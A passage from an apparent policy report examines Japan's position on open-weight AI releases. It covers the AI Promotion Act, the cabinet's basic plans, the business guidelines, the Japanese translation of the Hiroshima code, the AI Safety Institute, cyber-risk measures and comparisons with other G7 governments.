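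This could distort what the OECD learns. One purpose of the scheme is to identify and spread good practices. If nearly all the detailed answers come from companies that run their own models, the practices that stand out will be phased launches, misuse detection and quick fixes. A government that based guidance on the OECD's findings could easily set expectations that no open-weight developer can meet, without intending to discourage open release. It would also learn little about measures that suit published models, such as testing retrained versions and filtering training data.

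Developers that have not reported to the OECD may still follow the code, since filing a report is not one of its eleven actions. For several of them, there is better evidence in their own technical reports or in outside tests, such as CAISI's tests of Moonshot's models. But that evidence is scattered, and each developer chooses its own headings, a problem the common form was supposed to solve.

Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft could fill part of the gap by reporting on the open-weight models they host for customers, even if a model's developer is in China and can't report. But the cloud companies could not say how the developer filtered its training data or why it published the weights.

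## Has Japan declined to endorse restrictions on open release, and why?

Japan supports open-weight models and has not endorsed any rule or official recommendation that developers keep some weights private or publish them only under conditions. "Declined" is slightly too strong, because the government doesn't appear to have publicly rejected such a restriction. In its national AI plans, the government explains why it wants open models and prefers voluntary rules, but doesn't discuss whether some models are too dangerous to publish.

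### Support, refusal and silence

Four documents set out most of Japan's policy. Parliament passed the *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), usually called the AI Promotion Act, in May 2025. The Act provides for a national plan, and the cabinet adopted the *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) in December 2025 and *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) in July 2026. The *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, advise companies and have no legal force.

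| Date | Document | On open models | On restricting release |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | AI Promotion Act | No mention | No mention |
| December 2025 | First basic plan | Promises "open development" and support for open-weight models | No mention |
| March 2026 | AI Guidelines for Business, version 1.2 | Ask developers to consider social impacts when they publish a system as open source | No advice against publishing |
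| July 2026 | Second basic plan | Repeats the support for open-weight models | No mention, but promises to keep the AI Promotion Act under review |

In its first plan, the cabinet wrote "We will pursue open development" and told five ministries and agencies to foster a trustworthy AI ecosystem that includes open-source and open-weight models. It also wanted Japan to lead an international network built around that ecosystem. The second plan keeps this measure almost word for word. It drops the sentence about pursuing open development, but the change probably means little because the cabinet now wants research to proceed "in a diverse, innovative, and open manner".

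Both plans use "open-weight" in its ordinary sense, which is broader than the definition the G7 digital ministers adopted in May 2026, so Japan's support also covers models with restrictive licences.

About 180,000 public employees have access to GENAI, the government's generative AI platform. The second plan includes making the platform's software open source so that local governments can adopt it. This doesn't commit the government to publishing any model's weights.

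The publicly funded GENIAC programme has also supported at least one large open release, Rakuten AI 3.0. This shows that developers can release models openly after receiving public funding, but not that GENIAC requires them to do so.

Japan's promotion of open models does not amount to refusing restrictions, since a government could promote them while asking developers to hold back the most dangerous ones. An explicit refusal would be, for example, a minister ruling out limits on publication, or Japan objecting to a limit that another G7 member had proposed. Neither basic plan contains such a statement. Japan may have objected in private during the drafting of the Hiroshima code, but the published text doesn't record each member's position.

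### What the business guidelines ask

In the guidelines, the ministries ask companies that publish AI systems as open source to "consider any potential social impacts". The advice is in the transparency section, next to advice on disclosing information. The ministries do not explain which impacts matter or what a company should do if the impacts look bad. Still, considering them would have little point if a company could never decide to hold a model back as a result.

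The guidelines are more helpful on fine-tuning, which the code leaves unclear. Their advice on it appears in the chapter for developers, so a company that fine-tunes someone else's model apparently counts as a developer in Japan. The guidelines advise such a company to choose the original model carefully, checking its licence, training data and authenticity. But they cover only business activity, so they do not apply to a hobbyist who removes a model's refusals and uploads the result.

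The two ministries weakened their endorsement of the Hiroshima code in March 2026. The previous version of their guidance said developers of advanced AI systems "should comply with" the code, but in version 1.2 the ministries only encourage them to refer to it. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications made the same change in the Japanese text. In its newer outline, the ministry also changed an appendix's title from "Matters to be observed in developing advanced AI systems" to the name of the code.

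This change does little in practice to help an open-weight developer who can't monitor downloaded copies. The guidelines never had legal force, and the ministries still write that businesses "should act in accordance with" the Hiroshima guiding principles. Those principles have nearly the same headings as the code, including dealing with vulnerabilities and misuse after deployment. The ministries gave no sign that open release was the reason for the change. More likely, they wanted the guidelines to match a code that was always voluntary.

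### How Japan translates Action 6

The Japanese guidelines include a translation of the code that removes the ambiguity of the English word "release". This wording supports the view that Action 6 allows publication.

The Japanese text uses different words for launching a system and releasing its weights. Action 3, on transparency reports, uses 公表 (public announcement) for "release". Action 6 translates the risk of "unsanctioned release" as the risk of weights being 公開 (opened to the public) without permission. The text translates "proprietary and unreleased" model weights as just 非公開 (not public).

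A Japanese developer would therefore naturally read Action 6 as a duty to protect private weights and prevent unauthorized publication. The translation isn't conclusive, because the sentence about storing weights with limited access still covers advanced systems in general. But it shows how the government that launched the Hiroshima process presents the text to its own companies.

### What power does the state have over a release?

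The AI Promotion Act lets the Japanese government study and influence a release, but apparently gives it no power to stop one. The Act has 28 articles in four chapters, on general provisions, basic measures, the national plan and the cabinet-level headquarters that coordinates AI policy. It has no chapter on penalties or licences.

Article 13 of the Act provides for national guidelines, which the government issued in December 2025 to encourage voluntary efforts by everyone who develops or uses AI. Under Article 16, the government investigates AI trends and cases of harm, and can respond with guidance, advice and information. Businesses "shall cooperate" with government measures, according to the government's outline of the law, but the Act sets no penalty for those that don't.

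Suppose a Japanese developer plans to publish a model's weights, and three days before the release government testers find that the model can break into a regional power company's control systems. Officials can ask the developer for information, advise it to wait, remind it that the Act requires businesses to cooperate, and warn the power company. If the developer publishes anyway, the Act does not let officials fine it or issue it an order.

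Most companies would probably wait, because they care about their reputation and some want government subsidies or contracts. The government could make better use of that influence without a new law. For example, a funding agreement could require a developer to test altered versions of a model before publishing the weights. That would restrict release, but only for developers who accepted the funding.

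The Act would have less effect on foreign companies. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* reports that members of parliament were told during the debate that the Act should apply to foreign businesses too. But a developer with no office or customers in Japan has little reason to follow Japanese advice, and people in Japan can still download its model.

Other laws still apply to a model's contents. A 2026 amendment to Japan's privacy law lets organizations share personal data without consent when the recipient uses it only for AI development or other work that counts as compiling statistics. The amendment also introduces penalties for breaking these conditions, and regulators are still writing the detailed rules. A developer that relies on this exemption should be especially careful about publishing weights, because a model that can reproduce someone's medical record looks much less like compiled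 statistics.

### What does the AI Safety Institute do?

Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), founded in February 2024 and housed in a government technology agency, tests models and advises on how to test them. It has published an evaluation tool and guides to safety evaluation and red-teaming, all of which an open-weight developer can use before releasing a model's weights.

In the first plan, the cabinet promised to roughly double AISI's staff immediately, using Britain's AI Security Institute, which has about 200 people, as its benchmark. In the second, it wants AISI to evaluate the most capable models for national security threats and pass the results to the ministries that write rules and guidelines. Neither plan lets AISI block a release.

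Open release makes part of this work easier, because AISI can download a foreign model, study it without the developer's permission, and remove its refusals to find out what it can do. But to influence the decision to release the weights, AISI would need access to them beforehand, which requires the developer's cooperation.

### Did stronger hacking models change Japan's position?

By July 2026, the Japanese government was much more worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks but had not changed its position on open models. In December 2025, the cabinet had briefly mentioned cyberattacks as one of several national security risks. Seven months later, in the second plan, it said the threat was already materializing and warned of AI agents that find flaws, plan attacks and carry them out on their own.

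Japan's main response was a cybersecurity package called Project YATA-Shield. The government will send warnings to operators of critical infrastructure, starting with sectors such as finance before extending the measures to others. It also wants to use highly capable AI to find weaknesses in its own systems, and AISI will gather information on how well different models can hack.

All these measures would help whether an attacker used a hosted model or a downloaded one. They are consistent with a government expecting attackers to obtain capable models whatever it does. But Japan would need better defences even if it restricted open release, so YATA-Shield isn't evidence that the cabinet considered restrictions and rejected them.

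The more important change may be the government's promise to review the law. In December, it planned to use its existing powers to study risks. In July, it promised to "proactively and continuously review" its rules, including the AI Promotion Act, because of highly capable frontier models. It did not mention weights, and a review could just as easily lead to more testing or faster incident reporting.

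Timing also limits what we can learn from the second plan. The cabinet approved it on 14 July (MLex, 2026), two days before Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, so the cabinet could not have considered the results of the American and British hacking tests.

The next plan will therefore be a better test of whether Japan still supports open-weight models without conditions. The government intends to revise the plan about once a year, although the second came less than seven months after the first.

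### Where do other G7 governments stand?

Like Japan, the other G7 members appear to have no general ban on publishing weights. The members differ mainly in how much they require of developers before publication.

The United States encouraged open-weight models in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which left developers to decide whether to publish. In January 2025, the Biden administration had announced export controls on the weights of very large models (trained with more than 10²⁶ operations), but it exempted models whose weights were already public. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

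France, Germany and Italy apply the EU AI Act, so a French developer of a highly capable open model has binding safety duties, and the EU can fine it for ignoring them. A Japanese developer of an identical model would have only non-binding advice to follow if it sold nothing in Europe.

Britain has put more effort into research. Its AI Security Institute measures how far open-weight models trail hosted ones and recommends ways to limit the damage from a bad release, such as halting downloads. This non-binding advice addresses open weights more directly than Japan's plans or guidelines do.

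In May 2026, under France's presidency, the G7's digital ministers praised open-weight models but also called for weighing openness against security risks. Japan's plans include similar praise and a good deal about cybersecurity, but do not connect the two.

In early 2024, the Japanese government signalled a preference for strong AI regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. By the time parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in 2025, Japan had chosen a lighter approach, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* calls "innovation-first". This shift took about 15 months, so Japan's position could change again.

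### Building on other people's models

The economic case for Japan's position starts from the cabinet's concession, in the first plan, that the country had fallen behind in the scale of its AI investment. The cabinet saw a better opportunity in specialized products that draw on the knowledge of Japanese factories, hospitals and laboratories. The second plan called these products "vertical AI".

A shipyard, for example, might want an assistant that knows how its best welders deal with unusual joints. Training a language model from scratch would cost far too much. With open weights, the yard can train an already capable model on its own records and keep those records on its own computers. Keeping them in-house matters to the government, which worries about trade secrets leaking overseas.

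Supporters of restrictions can reply that a narrow rule would cover only models with dangerous abilities, such as helping with malware, which a shipyard doesn't need to weld a hull. This argument is persuasive for biological weapons, because a developer can leave much of the dangerous material out of the training data without making the model much less useful to everyone else.

This argument is less persuasive for hacking. Japan wants AI agents that can write software and run whole business processes, and a model that is good at finding and fixing faults in code is also likely to be good at exploiting them. A restriction based on hacking ability could therefore deny Japanese developers some of the best models to build on. They could still use slightly weaker models, so how much they would lose depends on how quickly the permitted models improve.

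### Avoiding dependence

The government's second argument is about control. Its second plan sets the goal of open "AI Sovereignty", which means working with other countries while avoiding excessive dependence on any one country or company. The government wants Japan to be able to choose between several models and keep essential systems running if a supplier fails. GENAI is supposed to put this into practice inside the government.

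If a foreign company cut off a hosted model, a tax office that relied on it would have to find a replacement immediately, while an office with its own copy of the weights could carry on. Open release offers this protection because the developer can't take the model back, which is also the main reason critics consider open release dangerous. To protect itself against foreign suppliers this way, Japan has to accept that developers can't take the model back from criminals either.

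Downloaded weights reduce the office's dependence on others but don't end it. The developer still decides whether to publish the next version, and the office needs chips and electricity to run the current one. It also has to trust that the model has no hidden flaws, which is hard to check when the developer has disclosed little about the training data. These are good reasons for Japan to develop its own models as well, as the government intends, but they don't justify stopping others from publishing theirs.

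A restriction would also not affect existing models. The tax office could keep using the weights it already had and would lose only the option of downloading a more dangerous successor. Its current weights might work about as well for translating letters or summarizing forms.

### Keeping the rules voluntary

In the business guidelines, the ministries give three reasons for using guidelines instead of detailed law. Japan needs AI to make up for a shrinking workforce, legislation changes more slowly than the technology, and detailed obligations might discourage innovation. They add that too many precautions can keep people from benefiting from AI, so precautions should match the risk.

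Japan also has a diplomatic reason not to push for a G7 rule on publishing weights. The Hiroshima code accommodates both the EU's binding law and the lighter American approach, and dozens of other countries support it. A rule on weights would force the G7 members to agree on which models are too dangerous, who decides and what happens to a company that disagrees. A fight over these questions could split a process in which Japan has invested a lot. The government doesn't make this argument in its plans, but it fits with their emphasis on international coordination and on frameworks that work together.

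Both versions are better arguments for keeping the rules voluntary than for saying nothing about publication. The G7 could recommend that developers not publish a model that passes a certain danger threshold, and keep that recommendation voluntary like the rest of the code. Members could still disagree about the threshold, but they agreed on a list of weapons and cyber risks for developers to test, so agreeing on a sentence about what those results mean for publication seems possible.

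### Is there enough evidence of harm?

Opponents of restrictions often argue that nobody has shown how much harm open models add. Japan's government doesn't rely on this argument in either plan, though it would support the government's position.

The argument is strongest for biology, where the evidence is still limited. A government that restricted publication based on that evidence would give up definite benefits to prevent a harm of unknown size.

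The evidence is better for cyberattacks, because testers can measure directly whether a model breaks into a system. They still can't predict from those tests how many real attacks a release will cause. But Japan's cabinet already considers AI-assisted attacks serious enough to justify a national defence programme, so it would be odd for the government to say the evidence is too weak to discuss publication at all.

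### A method that depends on correcting mistakes

The best objection to Japan's position comes from the government's own idea of good regulation, "agile governance", in which organizations assess the risks, try something, evaluate the results and revise their approach. The second plan urges everyone to adopt a spirit of "trying first" and compares policy to a "perpetual beta", a product that is never finished.

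An agile approach works well when people can correct their mistakes. A ministry can change a guideline and a company can update a hosted chatbot, but a developer can't revise weights that others have already downloaded. Releasing weights therefore requires more of the testing to happen beforehand than most other decisions do.

The government could reply that agility applies to its policy as a whole, because it can watch what happens with moderately capable open models and tighten its advice before dangerous ones arrive. That is reasonable if capabilities rise slowly enough for the government to respond in time. The second plan took less than seven months, which is quick for a cabinet document, but open-weight models take about as long to match today's best hosted models at hacking.

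Developers can also do little of the monitoring in Action 2 of the code after they publish a model's weights, because they can't see who is using it. In the second plan, the cabinet wants AISI to develop better ways to trace AI systems and to share information in a crisis. Investigators could ask a company that hosts a model for its records, but if an attacker has downloaded the model, the only records may be on the attacker's computer.

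Defenders of open release can answer that cloud companies keep records for the copies they host, and that developers should consider the loss of monitoring before publishing. Both answers are sound, but the second requires someone to decide that certain models should not be published, and Japan has avoided that subject.

### Would a Japanese restriction achieve anything?

A restriction on open release would provide very little protection if Japan adopted it alone. It would bind Japanese developers, whose models are mostly not the ones that worry security experts, while people in Japan and elsewhere would continue to download American, French and Chinese models.

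A G7 rule restricting open release would apply to Meta, Mistral and Cohere, but not to Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba. It might shift developers towards Chinese models, which would conflict with Japan's aim of avoiding dependence on any one country. This is probably the most practical argument against a ban. It is weaker against a rule that only delays publication, because a short delay burdens developers less and can still help defenders.

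The G7 could ask developers to give a government testing institute 30 days' notice before they publish a model with strong hacking ability. Japan could use that time to test the model and send warnings through YATA-Shield, and banks and power companies could fix the weaknesses that testing revealed. Developers would remain free to publish after the 30 days. Only a few models a year would qualify, and a shipyard waiting for one would lose a month.

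Chinese developers might ignore the request, but testers can sometimes begin testing a model before its weights are released anyway. The American and British institutes did this with Kimi K3 while Moonshot offered it only as a hosted model.
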